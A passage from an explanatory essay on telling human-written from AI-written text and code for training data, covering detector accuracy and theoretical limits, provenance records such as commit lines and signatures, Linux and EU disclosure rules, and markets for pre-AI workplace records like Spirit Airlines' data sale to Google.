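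A programmer has fewer choices than a novelist. After "for i in", a Python programmer who wants to repeat something $n$ times will very often type "range(n)", and so will a model. Human code is therefore predictable too, which weakens any test based on predictability. Having fewer choices also leaves less room for a watermark, since a model can't favour a green token where only one token is correct.

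Many teams also run a formatter, a program that gives every file the same spacing and line breaks. This removes layout habits that might distinguish a person's code from a model's. The formatter leaves names and comments unchanged, but a project's rules often standardise those too.

Human and AI lines of code are often interleaved, so labeling a whole file as one or the other often mislabels some of its lines, but a single line provides very little evidence of who wrote it. Mao and colleagues consider it "difficult if not impossible" to separate purely AI-generated code accurately in complex real projects.

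Detectors built for prose do badly on code. Wang and colleagues tested seven and found that each tended either to miss much of the machine-written code or to flag too much human code. They combined several detectors to balance the two kinds of error.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent evaluation, shows that detectors of machine-written code perform poorly on unfamiliar material. Its two million samples cover nine programming languages and include output from 77 models. The researchers trained detectors on solutions to algorithm puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and on research code and general software.

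The researchers scored detectors by macro F1, which combines the share of a class's items that a detector finds with how often its verdicts for that class are right, then averages the classes. A perfect score is 1. Detectors averaged 0.63 on familiar languages and puzzles, 0.42 on puzzles in new languages, and 0.20 on new kinds of software in familiar languages. Random guessing scored 0.46 over the whole test, higher than every detector the researchers had trained. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.62 on a sample when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

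The detectors had learned features of the puzzles, such as standard opening lines, that are weak evidence of authorship. They also shared a bias toward labeling code as AI-written. All of them wrongly flagged some of the same human-written samples, but they never all missed the same AI-written sample. Orel and colleagues found no obvious signs of AI style in those human-written samples, whose code differed from the human examples in the training data.

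In a separate test with four classes, the best detector labelled only 39% of hybrid code correctly and labelled 58% of it as AI. Some of those AI labels are defensible, because the hybrids include human programs that a model had completely rewritten. The detector also mislabelled 23% of human code, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to collect it. Newer detectors may do better, but testing them on familiar code won't show whether they do.

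### A ceiling on detection

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models will eventually defeat any detector. Their argument uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. TV is the largest difference, across all possible collections of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the collection and the probability that a person's does. It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no overlap.

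A detector's flagged texts are one such collection. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible detection rate over all false positive rates gives

$$\text{AUROC}\le \frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68, which is too low to be of much use on a single text. A detector that catches 90% of machine text with 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89.

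The formula is a theorem, but the prediction depends on total variation distance (TV) shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that TV did shrink with model size for GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. They had to replace the vocabulary with five groups of tokens to make the calculation feasible, so this is limited evidence about modern chatbots. Epoch AI's results suggest that TV is still high for plain output, because a detector can flag almost no human passages and miss under 1% of AI ones only if TV is close to 0.99. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which gives them a recognisable style, and don't usually train them to write like a random person. The experiments with humanisers and imitation suggest that someone who wants a model to pass as human can reduce TV.

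Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the distance grows with the amount of text. For $n$ independent samples from the same source, it approaches 1 exponentially fast:

$$\text{TV}_n = 1-e^{-nI+o(n)},$$

where $I$ measures how different the sources are on one sample and $o(n)$ is a term that becomes negligible beside $n$. Imagine a turn of phrase that appears in 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones. One sentence gives a TV of 0.2. With 25 independent sentences TV is about 0.69 and the ceiling on AUROC 0.95, and with 101 sentences TV is about 0.96 and the ceiling is above 0.99. The number of samples needed rises with the inverse square of the single-sample distance, so halving that distance means collecting about four times as much text.

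Pooling many texts from the same source works well for deciding whether a social media account is a bot, the example Chakraborty and colleagues give. It is less useful for an office where people use AI for some tasks and write others by hand. Pooling a thousand of an employee's e-mails can show that AI wrote many of them, but not which ones to discard.

### What a filter leaves behind

A developer who wants a human corpus can run a detector over the material and keep whatever it doesn't flag. Let $h$ be the human share of the input, $s$ the share of machine text the detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate. The human share of what remains is

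$$\frac{h(1-f)}{h(1-f)+(1-h)(1-s)}.$$

As AI use grows, a detector with the same error rates produces a less human dataset, because there is more machine text for it to miss. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 500 of 1,000 documents are machine-written, filtering keeps 495 human documents and 50 machine ones, so the result is 91% human. If 900 are machine-written, filtering keeps 99 human documents and 90 machine ones, so the result is only 52% human.

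The filter multiplies the ratio of human to machine documents by $(1-f)/(1-s)$, which is 9.9 here, whatever the ratio was before filtering. Eliminating false positives would raise the multiplier only to 10, while catching 99% of machine text instead of 90% would raise it to 99. Detector makers often advertise low false positive rates, which matter when a flag could get a student expelled. A corpus builder may prefer a stricter setting that catches more machine text but also discards more human text.

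| Machine share of input | Human share left: catches 90%, flags 1% of human text | Human share left: catches 99%, flags 10% of human text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 52% | 91% |

Even the weaker setting may be enough for the English-language web for now. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English-only pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Pew Research Center's figure for July was 10%, but it used a different threshold and did not correct for missed AI text. The example filter would leave a corpus that is 95% human if the rate is 33%, and 99% human if it is 10%.

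Real open detectors would do worse than the example. Open Pangram caught 72% of the machine text in one large English benchmark and flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages. At those rates, filtering a corpus that is 33% machine text would leave one that is 87% human. Discarding every page flagged by either open Pangram or Binoculars would raise this to about 93%. The two detectors miss different texts, so together they catch 87% of the benchmark's machine text, but they also discard about 7% of human pages. Both calculations assume the machine pages are entirely machine-written. Edited pages are harder to classify, and if most of the machine text had been humanised, a filter would remove almost none of it.

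### Whose writing gets lost

Researchers usually measure false positives on old text, but people may be writing more like AI as they read more of its output. Karr and colleagues tested published abstracts from 2023–2025 that they had not altered. Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%, while neither flagged any from a decade earlier. Some of the recent writers had probably used AI, and others may have picked up its phrasing. Nobody knows the proportions, because the finished abstracts are the only evidence of how they were written.

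If human style does drift toward AI style, a filter will discard more and more recent human writing. This would barely change the purity of the output. In the example with equal shares of human and AI text, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% lowers the human share of the output only from 91% to 90%. But the remaining human text would be the least like AI, so it would be a skewed sample of how people now write. Checking for drift requires new writing from people who were watched or logged as they wrote, such as the 95 texts written without AI help that Dycke and colleagues collected.

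The losses also vary by field. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts from 2023–2025 and 2% of the chemistry abstracts. Scores were higher for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, though that analysis included AI rewrites as well as originals. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, so the gap is not necessarily bias.

Web pages from before 2022 are better evidence of false positives, because AI use can't explain the flags. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of those that contained English and another language, over six times its rate for English-only pages. Binoculars flagged 2.8% of the same bilingual pages. A developer who filtered training data with open Pangram would lose more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages, with no sign of the error.

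Writers working in a second language may face a similar problem. Bloomberg cites an early test in which detectors classed more than half of the essays by non-native English students as AI-generated. Current commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes overall, but their error rate can still be high for a small group even when the average is low. Developers can check for this by running a detector on pre-2022 text from each group they care about. They can then collect extra material from the groups that lose the most text to false positives. This correction works only if the groups' false positive rates have stayed the same since then.

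## Recording authorship while the work is done

An AI tool can easily record that it produced a passage, because its software is running at the time. Proving that a person wrote a passage is harder, since no tool has access to everything the person consulted. Records made during the work are therefore more useful to developers for removing machine-written material than for certifying that the rest is human-written.

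### What each kind of record proves

The co-author lines and account names that coding agents leave on commits show that a tool took part, but not which code it wrote. Liu and colleagues found traces of 29 tools by searching for such marks. A co-author line is also plain text, so anyone can add or delete it.

An editor with a built-in assistant can keep a finer record by storing the source of each line as it appears. But Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* that only the tool vendors have data this detailed, so outsiders can't check it unless a vendor or employer shares it. The record also has gaps, because when a programmer pastes in code from a chatbot in a web browser, the editor can record the paste but not where the code came from.

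A keystroke history records every key press, deletion and paste, and when each happened. It is good evidence that someone entered the characters in that order.

Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and have so far been used mainly for images, audio and video. The tool that creates or edits a file attaches a digitally signed statement of what it did. Anyone can then check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. The credential is attached to the file, so text copied into another document loses it.

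A worker can also declare which parts they wrote. A declaration can cover AI use that no software recorded, such as a question to a chatbot on the worker's own phone, but its reliability depends on the worker's honesty.

### Why retyping defeats a keystroke log

Someone who reads a chatbot-written memo from a phone and types it into a monitored editor leaves a log with no pasted text. At 40 words a minute, retyping 600 words takes 15 minutes, which may be much quicker than composing them.

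Keystroke timing can help to expose copying. Writers tend to pause and revise as they compose, while people who are copying type more steadily. But a cheat can pause and revise on purpose, and a program can imitate human typing. An honest writer who drafts on paper and then types a clean version may also look like a cheat.

Paste logs also become weaker evidence of authorship once people have a reason to evade them. Suppose a chatbot writes half of an office's memos, and staff paste in 80% of the chatbot's memos and retype the rest. Of 100 memos, 60 would have clean logs, meaning logs that show no pasting. People wrote 50 of those, so a memo with a clean log has an 83% chance of being human-written. If a buyer starts paying extra for clean logs, and staff respond by retyping 90% of the chatbot's memos, the chance falls to 53%. A supervisor in the room could prevent this, at a much higher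 cost per memo.

### How one function loses its record

Suppose an agent writes a 20-line function that reads dates from invoices, and commits it with a co-author line. Git, the system that stores most projects' history, now links all 20 lines to a commit marked as AI-assisted.

Suppose a coding agent commits 20 lines of code. An engineer then rewrites eight of them, adds four new ones, and renames a variable that appears in three of the agent's other lines. Git attributes each line to the last commit that changed it, so when she commits her changes under her own name, it attributes 15 of the 24 lines to her, including the three in which she changed only the variable's name.

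The project then squashes the two commits into one, so its main history no longer separates the agent's lines from the engineer's. If the new commit message keeps the co-author line, all 24 lines appear to involve AI, and if someone removes it, none do. The original commits may survive on the branch where the work took place. Liu and colleagues could find such commits because they searched every branch of each repository, but many teams delete a branch after merging it.

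Finally, a programmer at another company copies the function into a different repository. The copy doesn't include the function's history, so Git attributes all 24 lines to this programmer and gives them the date of the copy.

| Stage | Lines the agent wrote | Lines Git links to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's commit | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| Engineer's edits | 12 of 24 | 9 |
| Squashed, co-author line kept | 12 of 24 | 24 |
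| Squashed, co-author line dropped | 12 of 24 | 0 |
| Copied to another repository | 12 of 24 | 0 |

A comment inside the code would have survived the squash and the copy. Xiao and colleagues quote one that reads "This function was written with Chat-GPT". In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for such comments in February 2024 and got 82,413 results, more than a quarter of them duplicates. A comment usually marks where the machine-written code begins but not where it ends, and it becomes misleading if people later rewrite the code below it.

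Squashing can also attach an AI mark to code that a person wrote. Of the 1,292 mentions of AI use that Xiao and colleagues found, 1,000 came from a single repository. GitHub Copilot had written pull request descriptions there, and developers reused them, with Copilot's credit, as squashed commit messages. The credit was accurate for the message but didn't show who wrote the code.

A project could avoid most of these losses by storing line-by-line authorship in the repository and having its merge tool preserve the record when it squashes commits. Code copied to other repositories would still lack the record. A data buyer could search for the earliest public copy of a function and use its authorship record, but this fails if the original is in a private repository.

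### Vouching is different from composing

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a co-author line, but it proves something different. The signer's software calculates a hash $H(m)$, a short fingerprint of the file $m$ that in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the hash with a private key $k$ to produce the signature

$$s=\text{Sign}_k\bigl(H(m)\bigr).$$

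Anyone with the matching public key can check that $s$ belongs to this file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Authorship isn't an input to the calculation, so the engineer's signature would be equally valid whether she had written all 24 lines or none of them.

Linux developers use a "Signed-off-by" line for a similar purpose, although it is ordinary text. The person who adds it certifies that they have the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line and requires a human submitter to review any AI-generated code, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. A patch that AI wrote entirely should therefore carry a person's sign-off, and a data collector who took sign-offs as proof of human authorship would mislabel it.

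A content credential adds a statement about origin to a digital signature, so its value depends on what the signer could know. An AI company can reliably certify that its model generated an image. The maker of a text editor can certify that a user typed all the words in a document, but not that the user thought of them.

### What open-source developers disclose

Most public evidence of AI use in code depends on developers choosing to leave it. In February 2024, Xiao and colleagues narrowed 207,062 GitHub repositories in five popular programming languages to 14,785 established projects. They searched commit messages, code comments and documentation for ChatGPT and Copilot, then checked the 3,004 matches by hand. The 1,292 genuine mentions came from 156 repositories, about 1% of the sample. This count is a minimum because the search covered only two tools and could find only declared use.

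Even when the notes are rare, developers could use them to find examples of people correcting AI output. Thirteen of the notes recorded people changing AI-generated code, including nine bug fixes.

The researchers also found 13 documents with rules or advice on AI, from 12 repositories. Six banned AI-generated contributions, four restricted AI use or urged caution, and three encouraged it. The testing library jqwik required contributors to have written 100% of what they submitted. The maintainer of the web component library Shoelace asked people not to submit AI-generated code even if they had altered it, but conceded that nobody could reasonably enforce this. Only the e-commerce framework Daffodil required contributors to disclose AI-generated code in their pull requests.

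Some larger projects have adopted bans since then. The Linux distribution Gentoo did so in April 2024. QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, followed in 2025 because its maintainers doubted that contributors could certify the origin of AI-generated code. A ban makes a project's new code more likely to be human-written, but it also gives anyone who breaks it a strong reason to leave no record of using AI.

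### Linux tries a disclosure rule and drops it

Under the Linux kernel's rules in July 2026, contributors who had used AI were asked to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version. A patch to the contributor guide included a warning that leaving out the line might impede acceptance of their work. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the affected commits if a court ruled against a model's maker over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw.

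Another developer, Christian Brauner, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). He argued that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put this proposal forward and noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before applying patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the AI had done, such as design, code generation or tests. That list would be more useful than the model's name to anyone collecting human-written code.

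Others wanted to remove the line. In a thread about dropping the requirement for LLM attribution, one developer called the data "flawed at best". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that it was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

The critics largely won. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the change on 15 October. A day later, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (Linuxiac, 2026) still described it as a proposal and said that Torvalds, the creator of Linux, opposes banning AI coding tools. By early November, the kernel's guidance on AI assistants had no section on attribution.

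Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, maintainers agreed that this information should go in the cover letter, an e-mail that introduces a set of patches. Public archives keep these e-mails, but Git doesn't normally store them with the code. Someone who downloads the kernel to train a model would have to find the right e-mail to learn how each change was made.

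The blog also warns of a legal risk. The US Copyright Office asks people who register a partly AI-generated work to say which parts a person wrote. The blog argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel people wrote, its licence will become unenforceable in the United States. This overstates the risk, since human-written code keeps its protection and much of the kernel is older than AI coding tools. But copyright holders may find it harder to prove which of the newer lines the law protects.

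### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Software must be able to read the marks, and people must have a way to check content for them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems. Providers don't have to mark anything their systems generated before August.

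The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the Commission's interpretation of the law, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. The marking requirement has exceptions for standard editing, such as correcting grammar, for changes that don't substantially alter the user's material, and for some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The guidelines count machine translation as an exempt change, so a text can need no mark even though a machine generated every word. Summaries must be marked, and so must rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

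The marking duty does not cover source code or comments that form an integral part of it. EU law therefore requires no replacement for the co-author lines that projects drop.

Internal documents have no general exemption from the marking duty. The guidelines waive it for some business systems, but only if the output is strictly technical, is meant for a small predefined group of professionals and isn't intended to leave the company. The waiver excludes AI systems offered to the public. An ordinary memo from a general-purpose chatbot doesn't seem to qualify, so the chatbot's provider would have to mark it.

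The employer, however, doesn't have to label the memo. Article 50(4) requires organisations that use AI to disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the guidelines, text on an internal network and professional correspondence don't count as published. Even published text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, including checking the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

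Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The fines give providers a reason to mark their output, and developers building a corpus could use the resulting detection tools to remove some machine-written prose. But providers don't have to keep a full history of each text, and the Commission only encourages websites to preserve the marks. People can also weaken a watermark by paraphrasing the text. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

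### The employer's logs

An employer that tracks AI use to enforce a mandate may already have much of what it needs to document authorship. Counts of log-ins or tokens don't help, but some companies store the full text of staff prompts. If an employer also stores the assistant's answers, it can compare them with finished documents. A long passage that appears in both is almost certainly machine-written, unless the employee gave it to the assistant first.

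A passage with no match in the log could be human-written, heavily edited or the work of a chatbot the employer doesn't control. If half of 100 paragraphs are machine-written and the log matches 70% of those, removing the matches leaves 50 human paragraphs and 15 machine ones, so the remainder is 77% human. That would be a useful first filter, but too weak to certify any one paragraph.

If the employer also sets a target for AI use, staff have a reason to falsify the record. A programmer who has written a function by hand can ask an agent to reproduce it, and the log will then list the agent as the author. Audits would deter this only if the penalties were severe. If a false label earns someone a $500 bonus and auditors check one item in 20, the penalty has to exceed $10,000 to outweigh the expected gain, even if the auditors catch every false label they check.

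Removing the reward for reporting AI use would be cheaper. An employer could require staff to learn the tools, judge their work on quality, and keep authorship records out of performance reviews. The tools could make the records automatically, and staff could correct any that overstate or understate their AI use without affecting their pay. Managers shouldn't have access to individual records, because employees also hide AI use when they expect a boss to trust their work less for it.

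Detailed logging is also surveillance. A keystroke history reveals how fast someone works, when they stop, and what they delete, such as a complaint about a manager. An employer can reduce the intrusion by storing only whether each passage was typed, pasted or generated, but without the timing and deleted text, auditors have less evidence to catch someone who retyped a chatbot's draft.

One compromise is to keep the full history on the employee's computer and give the employer only its hash. If an auditor later questions the document, the employee can hand over the history, and the hash will show whether anyone has changed it since. The employee could still retype machine-written text, but the employer wouldn't hold a minute-by-minute record of everyone's work.

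An employer that wants some verifiably human reviews or documents could ask for volunteers, pay them for the extra time and record only their volunteer sessions rather than log the whole workforce. It could also set a fixed date for deleting the raw logs. A supervisor could watch the sessions to rule out retyping of AI output, though this level of supervision would be far too intrusive as a routine condition of work.

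## Keeping and buying human-written data

Text that demonstrably predates the spread of capable text generators needs no detector or keystroke log, because its writer had no chatbot to copy from. People who collect such text often compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests.

### Steel from before the bomb

Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosion in July 1945 the air carried radioactive fallout into the metal. The contamination was slight, but it interfered with the most sensitive radiation detectors. Their builders used older steel instead, some of it salvaged from German warships that sank off Orkney in 1919.

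In March 2023 the software engineer John Graham-Cumming set up a website called Low-background Steel, which lists collections of material from before AI contamination. One of them is the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of public code that GitHub made in February 2020 and stored on film in a former coal mine in Svalbard. Robyn Speer maintained a database of word frequencies with data up to 2021. She stopped updating it in 2024 because machine-generated text had polluted her sources.

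Old text is easier to share than steel made before nuclear testing, but the contamination of new steel largely went away on its own. Most nuclear testing moved underground after 1963, the fallout decayed, and new steel is now clean enough for nearly every purpose. Machine-written pages don't decay, and no instrument can detect them the way a Geiger counter detects radiation.

### Proving how old a file is

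A file's date is weak evidence of when it was written because it comes from the computer's clock, and anyone can change it with a single command. Git also lets programmers choose the date on a commit, so someone could upload code today with a history that appears to begin in 2015. A web page can show an old publication date above text that its owner rewrote last week.

A copy held by an independent archive is much better evidence. The Internet Archive has saved web pages since 1996 and Common Crawl since 2008, and both record when they captured each page. Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, does the same for public source code. Buyers need to rely on the archive's capture date, because an archive that copies a backdated repository also copies its false dates. If two archives captured the same text before the cut-off, a buyer doesn't have to trust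 either one completely.

Private files rarely have such a witness, but their owner can create one with a trusted timestamp. The owner calculates the file's hash $H(m)$, the short fingerprint that digital signatures also use, and sends it to a timestamping service. The service adds the current time $t$ and signs both with its private key $k$:

$$s=\text{Sign}_k\bigl(H(m),t\bigr).$$

The service never sees the file. Years later, anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file existed at time $t$ in exactly its present form, provided the service was honest and nobody has broken the cryptography. Publishing the hash in a newspaper works similarly, with the printed copies as evidence of the date.

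One timestamp can cover a whole archive. The owner hashes every file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash remains to be timestamped. To prove later that a particular file was among a million, the owner needs only about 20 of the intermediate hashes.

A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date. A company that stamps its 2019 e-mails in 2026 proves that they existed in 2026, by which time a chatbot could have written them. Without an older stamp, the company has to rely on backups or recipients' copies to show that the e-mails date from 2019. Stamping today's files is still worthwhile because it prevents anyone from adding forgeries later unnoticed, but it can't show that a person wrote the files.

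### Where to draw the line

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is the usual cut-off for human-written text, though text generators were in commercial use before then. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and reported in March 2021 that the model was generating 4.5 billion words a day. That is about 2 trillion tokens a year, or roughly 1% of Villalobos and colleagues' lowest estimate of the text people upload each year. Customers probably published only part of it. A late 2022 cut-off is good enough for general prose, but early 2020 is a better choice for researchers who need near certainty.

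Code needs an earlier cut-off date than prose because GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The 2018 code that Daniotti and colleagues used as their human examples is old enough to be a safe choice.

No practical cut-off date excludes all machine text. Google launched its online translation service in 2006, and spammers were filling templates and shuffling synonyms before that. A cut-off early enough to avoid both would discard most of the web. It makes more sense to use the date to exclude chatbot text and to remove older machine text in other ways, such as dropping near-duplicate pages and pages that appear in many languages at once.

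Old text also becomes less useful as the world changes. It doesn't cover recent events, slang or programming languages. A model trained only on text from before 2020 would lack information about the newer tools its users work with. Developers can combine old and new text in pre-training, but a researcher studying how people write or review code today can't use work from 2019 instead.

The people who left text behind weren't a random sample either. The Enron e-mails come from about 150 people at one Texas company, many of them senior managers. Public archives overrepresent people who had internet access early, wrote in English and chose to publish. Most office work never reached the web, and developers have recently begun to pay for access to it.

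### An airline's records go to Google

Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026 and has been selling its assets under bankruptcy court supervision. In August, Google won an auction for the company's internal data with a $10 million bid. TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines* reports that bidding opened at $5 million and that the data company Mercor came second with $7.5 million. Google told Bomey (2026) that the data could help improve its products and AI models (*Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*).

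The lot covered nearly everything the airline's staff had written or recorded. Besides messages and shared documents, it included 3.4 million payroll records, 148,018 employee tax forms, 5 million crew pairings (sequences of flights that a crew works together), employment contracts and litigation files. Time cards went back to 2012 and employee records to 1986. Spirit left out its 97.5 million passenger profiles and 50.2 million loyalty accounts.

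Sources give conflicting estimates of the volume. The August figures come from a notice of the auction, and SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites much higher figures from a court filing released in November.

| Part of the data | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails | about 100 million | about 1.9 billion |
| Microsoft Teams items | 500 million | 664 million |
| SharePoint and OneDrive items | 37.7 million | 91 million |
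| Lines of code | about 30 million | about 30 million |

Counting copies may explain part of the gap, since one e-mail to 20 colleagues can leave 21 copies in a company's mailboxes. The lower figures continued to circulate after the court's decision.

The Association of Flight Attendants objected that the sale's privacy terms protected customers but not employees. Its president, Sara Nelson, said in a statement carried by CWA, the parent union, "We did not and do not consent." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, supported the objection in a brief to the court. In October, 121 members of Congress (2026) wrote to both companies that Spirit had collected far more private information about its workers than about its customers. They asked the companies to exclude timecards, payroll data and any Microsoft 365 content containing flight attendants' information.

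Google had said from the start that a third party would remove personal information before Google received anything. 虎嗅网's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026) reported in August that Google would choose and pay the firm that did this. Under the terms Google later accepted, the firm can't certify the data until an independent reviewer, chosen in collaboration with the union, has examined the firm's assessment of the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees. Google also agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents, and promised not to try to identify anyone.

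The court approved the sale on 17 November 2026. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Judge Sean Lane found that the procedures for preparing the data comply with data protection law. A rival's later offer of $12.5 million did not change the outcome. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* reports that the flight attendants' union had agreed to drop its objection if the final order kept the new protections. Other unions also withdrew their objections.

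Spirit operated until May 2026, so the last three and a half years of its e-mail come from the chatbot era and may include AI-written text. Google could sort the messages by date using mail-server records, which are decent evidence because Spirit had little reason to falsify them. But removing names changes the text, so a cleaned message no longer matches the hash of the original. The firm that removes the names would also have to certify the original's date.

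### The market in work records

Much smaller companies are selling their records too. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, added data sales in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 deals by October. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) gives the example of Keelan Miskell, who closed a cryptocurrency startup this year. He received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its documents and messages.

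Heise's *Lucrative internal data* reports that startup archives typically sell for $10,000 to $100,000, and that one firm took in more than $1 million for almost 100 of them. If the total was close to $1 million, the average price was near the bottom of that range.

Some buyers approach companies that have not failed. Eight days after the AI startup Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's chief executive refused, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). According to the same article, the data company Protege had handled at least $100 million in data deals so far in 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes an AI company's interest in buying a single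 journalist's notes.

Google has also tried to buy code directly from its authors. In June 2026 it invited some developers of popular Android apps to join a confidential pilot that would pay them for the code behind their apps and for archived projects. They would keep their intellectual property and could sell the same code elsewhere. The invitation didn't mention AI, but a page it linked to did. Google has not published its prices.

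### What the prices show

Buyers' explanations suggest that they are paying for records of how people work rather than for human authorship, so these sales may not show that human-written data has become scarce. A company's records show the steps behind finished work, which public text leaves out. A support ticket might describe a fault, a chat might contain the engineers' theories about it, and a code change might fix it. Developers want such sequences to train agents to do office work. Surge AI, for example, uses them to build simulated workplaces where agents practise.

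Nick Heiner, who leads that work at Surge, values conversations with variety and depth. Sunset, a rival of SimpleClosure, bases its valuations on headcount, years in operation, volume of data and how the team used its software. Counting years in operation gives age some influence, but a company that ran from 2021 to 2026 would score the same on that measure as one that ran from 2014 to 2019.

No buyer or broker quoted in this coverage mentions paying more for records from before 2022, or for proof that people wrote them. SmarterArticles argues that code from before AI assistants should be especially valuable because of model collapse, but cites no sale at a higher price. Miskell's sale suggests some buyers don't insist on old material. He said his team had worked on the startup for two and a half years, so they must have started after ChatGPT's release.

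Buyers might pay a premium for human authorship without anyone announcing it. A researcher could look for one by comparing archives that match in size, industry and completeness but differ in age. That comparison could mislead, because old records show people using outdated software, which makes them less valuable for training agents to work in today's offices. If a buyer paid $20,000 more for certainty that people wrote the records and $20,000 less because the tools were obsolete, the premium wouldn't show in the price.

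The price per message is also inconclusive. 虎嗅网 calculates that Google paid 1.67 US cents for each of Spirit's 600 million e-mails and Teams messages. The November figures give about 0.4 cents, and both calculations treat the code and other records as free. Prices this low could reflect a large supply of old office messages with few buyers so far, or uncertainty about what the messages are worth, since no company has published a test comparing training on real workplace records with the alternatives.

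The mixed authorship of records from companies with AI mandates may not matter in a simulated workplace, where an agent is rewarded for fixing a fault regardless of who wrote the original ticket. It matters more if a developer wants the agent to learn how experienced people reason. In that case, it is worth separating out the records written before the company adopted AI and asking the seller for the date of the company's mandate.

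### Paying people to write without AI

Developers who need new human work can commission it. Mercor had a network of more than 300,000 experts by September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). For Python examples, it might recruit contributors to open-source Python projects. It also looks at candidates' work histories and academic citations. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor pays some experts up to $200 an hour. Its chief executive says AI companies hire people who used to work at firms such as Goldman Sachs because the firms don't want to hand over data that would help automate their business.

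Such checks establish that a contractor is qualified, but they don't show who does the work. Identity checks have the same limit. A platform can compare a passport with live video of the contractor's face, which helps stop one person from working under several names or selling an account. But the right person can still retype a chatbot's answer from a phone, even if software blocks other programs on their computer.

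To show that a person composed a text, someone has to control what the writer can consult. The most reliable way is to run the session like an exam. Writers leave their devices outside, work on computers that can't reach an AI tool, and first see the task in the room, so that they can't memorise a chatbot's answer beforehand. They can use a fixed set of reference material. The supervisor then signs a statement of these conditions together with the hash of each finished file. A later buyer can check that the file is the one written in that room, but still has to trust the supervisor.

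If experts earn $200 an hour and write 500 words in that time, and a supervisor on $50 an hour watches five of them, each word costs 42 cents, excluding the cost of the room. A million words would cost $420,000. If Spirit's messages average 40 words, Google paid about a thousandth as much per word at the August volumes. Supervised writing is far too expensive for pre-training text, but 100 expert verdicts that take an hour each would cost only $21,000, which is affordable for checking a reward model or measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes.

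The money may not attract a representative group of engineers. METR's trouble recruiting developers who would work without AI suggests that many would refuse or choose their tasks carefully. Those who agree may be unusually comfortable without AI, or may need the income. The setting also changes the work, because an engineer in a supervised room can't ask a colleague about strange code or leave a problem overnight. The results may therefore differ from what the same engineer would produce in the office.

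### The people who wrote the records

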